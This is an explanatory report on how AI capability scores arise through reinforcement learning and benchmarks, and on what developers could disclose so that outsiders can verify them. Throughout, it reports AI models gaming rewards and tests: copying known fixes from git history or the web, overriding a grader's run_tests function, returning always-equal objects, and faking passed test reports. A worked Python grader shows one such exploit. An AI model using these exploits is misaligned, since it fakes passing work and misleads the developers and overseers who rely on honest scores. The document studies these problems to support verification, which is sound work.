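# Disclosing reward specifications and evaluation suites so that outsiders can verify AI capability claims

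## How a reported capability gain is produced and where it can mislead

A capability claim is a developer's statement that an AI model can do something, or does it better than an earlier model. Developers usually support such a claim with a score, the share of test tasks that the model completed. They run many of these tests themselves, and the people who act on the scores can rarely check the ability behind them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) compare that ability to what economists call a credence good, something whose quality the buyer cannot assess directly. They write that regulators are not much better placed, since regulators see public scores, incident reports and news coverage, but not the capabilities themselves.

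A score can go up because the model got better, because it exploited a flaw in the program that scores it, or because the developer changed the test. Knowing how a gain was produced helps distinguish these causes.

### From training task to published score

Reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt, has become central to how the leading developers train language models. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe how it works. The developer gives the model a task and the model attempts it, usually many times. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each attempt counts as a success. The training software then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour)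 so that the strategies behind the successful attempts become more likely.

Each attempt takes place in an environment, which consists of the task and the files, tools and permissions the model has while it works. For a software task, the environment might be a copy of a real code repository with a bug in it, plus tools to edit and run code. The grader might run tests that fail until the model fixes the bug. The reward specification consists of the tasks, environments and graders, and the weight each one carries in the reward. Developers build some of this in-house and buy some from specialised vendors, commonly for $200 to $2,000 per task. The market remains largely closed to outsiders.

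The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates how many choices go into a reward specification. The Qwen team took software tasks from open-source datasets and from repositories that it had automatically converted into environments. It estimated how often a model passed each task, then discarded tasks that were very easy or whose failures were mostly noise. The reward depended on whether the model finished the task, with penalties for exceeding a turn limit and for malformed tool calls. For a separate set of shorter coding problems, the team's own models, rather than people, generated candidate tests, and the team kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. If many solutions shared a mistake, it could in principle get through that filter and into the reward.

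Training produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, from which the developer must pick one. Picking the checkpoint with the highest test score and then publishing that score tends to overstate the model's ability, because the score probably reflects some luck as well as ability. Developers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as *PragReST* (2026) did with a selection set that shared no items with its test benchmarks. Luck matters most when the test is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a peak score of 66.7% that fell to 55.6% in a later evaluation. The margin of error was plus or minus 16 points on a 36-item test, compared with 4.4 points with 500 samples.

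The developer then runs the chosen checkpoint through an evaluation suite, which consists of the test tasks, their graders, the scoring rules and the run settings. During the test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The choice of harness can change the score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the coding tool made by its developer, Anthropic. The size of the effect varies by benchmark. When the Qwen team published its model's scores under several harnesses, they ranged from 70.6% to 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 25.8% to 36.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A developer that publishes a single score has usually already chosen the harness, tasks,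 graders, scoring rules and run settings behind it.

### Ability, reward and score

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader or environment instead of doing the intended task. It is possible because graders check a proxy for what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of passing tests as a proxy for working code. One common exploit involves git, the system programmers use to record changes to a codebase. Many coding benchmarks reuse real bugs that someone has since fixed. If the environment's copy of the repository still contains its later history, the model can pass the tests by finding the fix there and copying it.

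Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a misleading gain at Poolside, the AI developer where they work. Over a weekend, one training run's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard. Scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. Staff read the model's attempts and found that it was taking solutions from the git history. They removed the history, and on further review they found attempts to get the solutions from GitHub, web archives and package registries.

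Poolside could work this out because it had the attempts and the other scores. Someone who saw only the 64% would have had to ask whether training improved the model's ability or only its reward, and whether the published score measures that ability at all. These questions can have different answers. A model may learn exploits in training and then take a test that blocks all of them, in which case the score isn't misleading even though the reward rose for the wrong reason. Or a model from a sound training run may take a test whose answers are available in the environment, which can inflate its score.

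Reward hacking during training and inflated evaluation results often share a cause. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a bug in the official SWE-bench environments that left the commits containing the fixes in place, and notes that it could lead to both problems. Exploits learned in one setting can also carry over to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on a number puzzle with a hackable grader, then tested them on HumanEval, an ordinary programming test. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits.

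None of this requires judging whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. NIST, the US standards institute, holds that only the evaluator's intent matters for measurement, because a test solved in an unintended way may be measuring something else. But the evaluator's intent is not always clear either. At Poolside, a model working on a graphics task found a similar published program and drew on it without copying it. Staff did not think they could dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of programming.

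These problems distort some scores far more than others. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, of which only 26.1 points came from passes without cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark whose grader works from its own clean copy of the code, found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, and none of them changed a model's rank. Not every high score is suspect, but readers cannot tell from the score alone which kind of test it came from. Training is no more visible to them. One founder of a company that sells training environments told Barber and Denain that even he would struggle to say how his customers use them.

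### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 100 problems. The figures are made up.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems passed | 65 | 80 | +15 |
| Passed by an exploit | 1 | 12 | +11 |
| Passed by doing the intended work | 64 | 68 | +4 |

The developer reports a gain of 15 points, and every number in the announcement is correct. But the gain is 4 points if we count only the problems that the models solved in the intended way. The other 11 points, nearly three quarters of the reported gain, come from the models getting better at finding exploits.

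The 4-point gain also needs some care, because it treats an exploited problem as a failed one, and a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. If someone closed the loopholes and ran both models again, the new model could score anywhere from 68 to 80 and the old one 64 or 65, so the gain could be anywhere from 3 to 16 points. The difference can be large in practice. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Counting all of those as failures would cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor removed the git history and restricted internet access, the model still scored 73.0%. It could apparently solve many of the problems it had been looking up, although these restrictions don't rule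 out contamination from fixes it may have seen in training.

The developer's improvement from 64 to 68 in the example may also be due to chance. With 100 problems per model, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 13 points if the two results are treated as independent, and somewhat less if the models are compared problem by problem.

Reward hacking by an older model can hide a newer model's progress. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Fable 5 had passed and confirmed reward hacking on 36 of them. The later Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the 49, with confirmed hacking on 4. The drop of 13 passes is partly built in, because the newer model could not score higher on a set of tasks the older one had already passed. Passes without confirmed hacking rose from 13 to 32. Luo and colleagues,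 who work at the data company Scale AI, did not hold access to git history and the network constant between the two models, and they warn that a change in the setup may explain some of the drop in hacking.

### What it means to verify a claim

Verifying a capability claim means that someone outside the developer checks whether the evidence supports it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) distinguishes verification, which concerns the product itself, from validation, which concerns whether the product fits its intended purpose. Checking a capability claim takes some of both, because a developer can correctly compute a score from a test that measures the wrong thing.

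An outsider can check the claim in three ways. The most obvious is to re-run the same suite on the same model and see whether the score matches. In the invented example, the new model would again pass about 80 problems, by about the same exploits, so the re-run would confirm the score without showing whether the capability gain is real. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) makes the same point about scientific results, where several groups can reproduce a finding and still share an identical bug.

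Inspecting the evidence means reading the transcripts of the original run's attempts, the grader's decisions and the code. This is the check that would reveal the twelve exploits, provided that the developer hands over complete records. It requires judgement, so reviewers can disagree. When two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing attempts as legitimate or not, they agreed on 34.

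The third way is to confirm that the developer followed the procedure it described, including whether it chose the checkpoint before it saw the test results and whether the score of 80 came from the first run or the best of five. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could improve on self-reporting by watching evaluations alongside the developer's researchers, and points out that they would need enough access to be sure that the model under test is the right one. These inspectors can establish that a developer kept to its procedure, but not whether the procedure was any good.

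It also matters who does the testing. A developer's own staff have the best access and the most to gain from a good result. Contractors add staff and sometimes expertise from outside, but the developer pays them and may decide what they test and publish. Independent bodies set their own questions and can refuse to endorse a result. According to Rogero's summary, for example, the evaluator METR declined to treat its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Independence is a matter of degree, however, and Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from the companies they evaluate or sell services to them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the start-up Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over them, but it has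 also developed a dozen safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

All of these checks depend on what the developer is willing to reveal. Four disclosures bear most directly on the doubts above:

- Grader code and environment descriptions address the doubt that training rewarded something easier than the intended work.
- The evaluation suite, complete with scoring rules and run settings, addresses the doubt that a change in the test or the harness produced the gain.
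- Measured hacking rates address the doubt that a large share of the passes came from exploits.
- Held-out results, from test tasks kept away from training and from the people who tune the model, address the doubt that the gain is confined to familiar tasks, a real possibility given that the coding agents in *SpecBench* (2026) nearly all did well on the visible tests and differed clearly only on the held-out ones.

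## Reward specifications: grader code and environment descriptions

A single line in a grader, or one file left in an environment, can cause training to reward something easier than the intended work. To rule this out, an outsider needs a reward specification detailed enough to reveal any such line or file.

### What a full specification contains

A reward specification starts with the tasks, including where they came from, how many there are of each kind, and which ones the developer filtered out. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, lists its training prompts by source and gives the number used in each run. For example, the reinforcement learning run for the Think model used 3,000 prompts from one set of mathematics problems, and the run for the Instruct model used 14,000 from the same set.

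The specification for each environment includes the image, which is the snapshot of files and programs that every attempt starts from. It also includes the permissions, which determine whether the model can access the internet, read the tests or edit them, and the task description given to the model, since this may name files or functions that the grader relies on.

Unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right output, are the easiest graders to disclose because they are already code. For the many tasks without such tests, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward is calculated. An answer earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids, and the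 reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a medical question might say that the answer should name the right drug (weight 5) and the dose (weight 3), and should not recommend a dangerous combination (weight 2). An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids the combination gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. To reproduce that score, an outsider needs the criteria, the weights, and the grading model's name and instructions.

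A learned reward model is a neural network that the developer has trained to score answers, usually on examples of good and bad ones, and it has no written criteria. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such networks that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for its model R1. One scored helpfulness and learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. The other scored safety and learned from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

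The weights and penalties determine how the graders' outputs combine. In DeepSeek's mathematics and coding tasks, a correct answer and the right format counted equally. The company later added a reward for language consistency, the share of words in the model's reasoning in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

A specification can also change during training. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second stage, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly dropping some of the criteria at every step, so that the model cannot settle on a template that satisfies a fixed list. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, the graders compare attempts at the same task with one another, so the reward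 for a passing attempt depends partly on the other attempts.

Developers also step in when something goes wrong, for example by repairing a grader and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside reviewers should see a log of these decisions. Each repair may be reasonable, but a long series of them is a kind of optimisation that could remove the warning signs without removing their cause.

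### A flaw that the prose leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a model on an invented task, which is to write a Python function called `median` that returns the middle value of a list. The developer describes the grader in one sentence: it runs unit tests on the model's code and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. The sentence is accurate. The grader looks like this:

```python
def run_tests():
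    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5

exec(submission)   # runs the model's code
run_tests()        # stops with an error if a test fails
reward = 1
```

The first three lines define the tests. The `exec` line then runs the model's code inside the same program, and in Python a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name. If the model's code includes its own `run_tests` that does nothing, the grader calls that version, no test fails and the reward is 1, even if `median` is wrong or missing. A reviewer who knows Python could find this flaw in a minute by reading the code, but not from the one-sentence description, which leaves out the order in which the code runs.

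Moving the `exec` line to the top would close this loophole, because the real tests would then replace the fake ones. But the function could still pass both tests by returning an object programmed to count as equal to everything.

*Steering RL Training*, a project that compared defences against reward hacking, used the same flaw in a real experiment. It trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model's code could overwrite. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. The model found the exploit in every training run, typically within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models used it to pass with wrong code 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they wrote correct code but still included their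 own version of the test function. When the project closed the loophole and trained on the same problems, the hacking rate stayed near zero.

### Levels of disclosure

There are several options between a one-sentence description and the complete code. The last row of the table adds rollouts, the recorded attempts from the training run.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
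|---|---|---|
| A sentence of prose | Whether this type of grader suits the task at all | Nearly every flaw, including the one above |
| A catalogue of environment types, with counts and weights | Which skills the training targeted, and how close they are to the published tests | Whether any particular grader works |
| A sample of environments, with code | Whether those graders have flaws, and roughly how common flaws are | Rare flaws, and how typical the sample is if the developer chose it |
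| The code of every environment and grader | Any flaw that a reviewer can find or provoke | Whether the model found the same flaws |
| The code and the rollouts | How often the model used each exploit, and when it started | How the model behaves on new tasks |

A sample is much more informative if the outsider draws it at random, but it still has to be fairly large. If 1% of a large pool of environments are flawed, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including a flawed one. Reaching 95% takes a sample of about 300, assuming the reviewer recognises a flaw on sight.

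To make inspection less risky for the developer, Apollo Research suggests that the reviewer could look at an old training run, or at only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Its post is about detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, but a reviewer could use the same approach to check capability claims. The reviewer would then naturally inspect the stretch of training in which the score rose fastest.

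With the full code, an outsider can also write a stricter grader and see where the two disagree. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems built this way, with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and one secure grader for comparison. The gap between the exploitable and secure graders' rewards is only a rough measure of hacking, because some of the gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that the weaker tests let through. Someone still had to read the attempts to tell the two apart.

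Rollouts allow this reading, although they are hard to interpret without knowing how the developer filtered them and turned them into rewards. Rubric exploits can also be hard to recognise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among them, none of which is as obvious as a rewritten test function. The study gave graders known biases to test whether a tool can detect the resulting hacking from the rollouts.

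### How much a weak grader matters

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect of changing only the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. Within each subject, the two runs used the same prompts, rubrics, grading instructions and training settings, but different graders. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on about 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

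The panel took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate. Because it counts only unanimous rejections, it probably understates exploitation.

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's marks improved much less and then levelled off. The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15% to 21% in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

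The grader's instructions, which were to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, would not have revealed this. The most common error, about a third of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, was to accept an answer that met one part and missed another. Both graders received the same instructions and made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. A developer that publishes its grading prompt without naming the grading model therefore omits important information. Publishing a sample of the grader's actual decisions would be more useful still.

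The rubrics had a different problem, which an outsider could have found by reading them. About 90% of their weight went to what an answer should contain, and less than 9% to whether its claims were true or it avoided something undesirable. The panel compared the original model's answers with those of the model after medical training with the strong grader. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a different weighting, so they present the link between the weighting and the drop in quality as a correlation.

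These results come from one training run per configuration, and the models on the panel may share blind spots with the graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes a competing view, stated in its subtitle, that "LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards". Both may be right about different errors. Random mistakes can average out over many attempts, but a mistake that a model can reliably trigger tends to become more frequent as training continues.

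### Hackable environments and what models learn from them

A flawed grader may also affect a model's behaviour outside the tasks it grades. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's production coding environments also showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated evaluations. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of a model it had deliberately trained to seek reward.

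*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published in March 2026, describes a rebuilding of the 2025 experiment with open models and tools. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, explain that they rebuilt it because outsiders could not tell how far the 2025 result depended on Anthropic's own models and environments, whose details were not public.

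They used competitive programming problems and left the grader open to the three exploits from Anthropic's study. A model could return an object that counts as equal to everything, end the program with a success code before the tests run, or change the test report to "passed". The reward gave passing the tests a weight of 4 and correct formatting a weight of 1. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, then used a prompt that didn't mention the exploits.

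The reward hacking was easy to reproduce. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to hack in most settings tried. When knowledge of the exploits came from documents instead, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misalignment was much less consistent. The model from one Olmo run gave misaligned responses in 65% of trials on the Frame Colleague test, but in no more than 5.5% on the three other tests reported. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* likewise describes a model that learned some hacking strategies without becoming more broadly misaligned.

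Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differed from Anthropic's. Their models may have been too small, and three exploits may be so easy to memorise that the model learns nothing more general. Something in Anthropic's proprietary training may also have mattered, but they cannot test this without knowing what it was. Other researchers can examine the replication more easily because the team released its environments, prompts, synthetic documents and settings, along with some checkpoints and rollouts. It withheld the training code, which depends on internal infrastructure, but provided instructions for repeating the runs with a public library.

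### What developers have released

DeepSeek published the rules for R1's rewards, including formulas, weights and the timing of each stage, in a peer-reviewed article. Guo and colleagues list the models, smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and samples of the training data as released, but not the grader code, the trained reward models or the full set of prompts. A reader can learn that a correct final answer to a mathematics problem earned a reward, but not how the program checked whether two differently written answers were the same.

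The Olmo 3 release discloses much more. Its technical report gives the prompt counts and describes the grader for each domain, such as a program that runs test cases on submitted code. Golechha and colleagues chose Olmo 3 for their replication because its developer had made the whole training pipeline public and released checkpoints from every stage.

Other developers have released most, but not necessarily all, of the material. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained that model on 21 environments and 37 datasets and released most of the environments. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) states that the company's training software is also open. Outsiders can therefore inspect most of the graders but cannot rule out an important flaw in the environments NVIDIA held back. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) comes with public training code and recipes, but states that the release may lack some services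 and configurations used in the actual run.

Xiaomi's release for MiMo-V2.6 includes environments with their graders, training software and records of how training progressed. The company describes the environments as "curated task environments", so it is unclear what share of the original run they represent. Xiaomi tested the package by training a 9-billion-parameter model and reports consistent gains. This is useful evidence that the environments work, but it does not independently confirm the largest model's gain. That model has about a trillion parameters, and its score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during a $2.6 million training run.

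Smaller claims are easier to check in full. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with only about 6,000 training examples raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. The release includes the code, scripts, data pipeline and safeguards against reward hacking, so another group could inspect the graders and repeat the training.

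These releases are all for open models. They show that publishing a reward specification is technically feasible, but they are weaker evidence of what a company with a closed model could accept, since it has more trade secrets to protect.

### Limits of reading the specification

Even a complete specification does not determine what a model learns. EleutherAI fine-tuned models from two families on the same examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 new kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. This suggests that two models can learn different habits from the same training examples. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so the numbers may not carry over to reinforcement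 learning.

Chance also affects whether a model learns to hack its reward. In one defence that *Steering RL Training* tested, a monitor with 90% accuracy flagged reward hacking and the training software subtracted a penalty. The model learned to hack in one of three runs with different random seeds. Settings outside the reward can matter too. In an early comparison, Golechha and colleagues changed only the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The hacking rates were similar, but with the stronger penalty the model more often wrote out reasoning about solving the problem and then submitted a hack. A reviewer who finds a flaw in a grader therefore knows that the model could have learned to exploit it, but needs the rollouts or a test of the finished model to find out whether it did.

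Learned reward models are harder to review than grader code. A reviewer can follow the `median` grader line by line, but the network that scored helpfulness for DeepSeek had the same architecture as R1, and nobody can tell from its weights which answers it will score highly. The reviewer has to test it with answers designed to earn a high score without deserving one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of graders for mathematics, found that even simple patterns could fool model-based graders. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. Reviewers need access to a reward model to test it properly, and a description of its training data is a poor substitute.

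There is also too much material for reviewers to read in full. Each training step for MiMo-V2.6 used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. At one minute per attempt, a person would need more than ten working weeks to review a single step, and it would likely take longer because the attempts averaged over 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Reviewers would have to rely on samples and on models that read the attempts for them, and those models can make the same mistakes as other model graders.

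A training run may also use thousands of environments, some of them bought from the outside vendors that Barber and Denain describe. The developer may not be free to publish the vendors' environments, but it could still state in its catalogue which ones it bought and how much of the training they accounted for.

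## Evaluation suites: tests, scoring rules and run settings

A reward specification can reveal what training encouraged, but the score in an announcement comes from a test with its own tasks, grader and settings. To re-run that test, or just to interpret its score, an outsider needs to know:

- the exact version of the model, which may differ from the one on sale
- the tasks, including any that the developer left out
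- the grader, and how the developer checked that it works
- the harness and the prompts
- the tools the model had, and whether it could reach the internet
- the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers) and any limits on tokens, turns or time
- how many attempts the model had at each task
- how many times the developer ran the test, and how it chose which run to report
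- the margin of error
- the transcripts, which record how the model arrived at each answer

A single missing detail can make a score hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which reports on an analysis by Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. A model that passes 70% of 477 problems could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set. Epoch also found that one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the same questions through some of the companies that host it and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised.

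Epoch AI provides much fuller documentation for its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the entire prompt, the limit of one million tokens per problem, the point at which the model must submit an answer (660,000 tokens) and the versions of the eight software libraries it can use. Epoch also publishes its code and the transcripts for a few public problems, but keeps most of the problems private.

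An outside group can reproduce a developer's score if it has enough detail about the evaluation. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports that it matched OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 before testing other models on the benchmark. It used OpenAI's own coding tool as the harness, fixed several issues in the testing software, and documented its hardware because that can also affect coding scores.

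### Errors in the tests themselves

Reproducing a score doesn't help much if the grader is wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding problems from open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of the problem and the code before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem to filter out unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team re-checked any flaw they reported.

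They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. One problem asked for a program to read Python's type hints, but every solution failed unless it contained a function named `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered that bug and two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

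OpenAI audited problems that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of the problems.

Flaws like these lower the score of a model that does the work properly and help one that has memorized the original fix, which contains the names and extra features the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the real project had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

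OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by using GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the answers, so another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

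OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within months. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). Most flaws made tasks unfairly hard, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

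If 27.4% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 72.6%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Tasks with thin tests cannot explain the whole gap, since no longer counting them as impossible raises the ceiling only to about 77%. The model may have guessed the names that the strict tests required, remembered the original fix or looked it up, as models did at Poolside and in Cursor's audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of such copying.

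FrontierMath also had errors, even though its mathematics problems each have a single correct answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after people had checked the results, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

People found all of these errors because they could inspect the individual problems. SWE-bench Pro has a public set, so OpenAI or anyone else could audit it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit, which found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

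Outsiders could not have checked FrontierMath in the same way. Only Epoch and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, have access to a large part of it. Private tests have advantages, mainly in preventing contamination, but their users depend on the owner to look for mistakes and admit them. The same applies to tests that developers write for themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, reports results from several internal benchmarks, including sets of design, data science and database tasks.

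### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. Models have to work out the rules by playing, and they score higher if they need fewer actions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation that runs the benchmark published the model's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

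| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores paired in ARC Prize's summary come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. Changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored higher at the lowest effort setting than at any setting with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

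A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that a test should include both features because its products use them.

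ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness. Both positions are reasonable. A customer choosing a product probably cares more about the score with its own features, while someone measuring how much the model itself improved needs the harness to stay the same.

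OpenAI's announcement put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, but Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how this comparison spread and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large. Sol's 38.3% cannot be used to compare the two models in OpenAI's harness, because it comes from the public games and Astra's score comes from a set that ARC Prize does not publish.

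Comparisons between companies have the same problem. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

Outsiders who know the harness may still be unable to see everything the model did in it. The Provider Adapter passes Astra's reasoning from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, so part of the model's work would be hidden even in complete transcripts of these runs.

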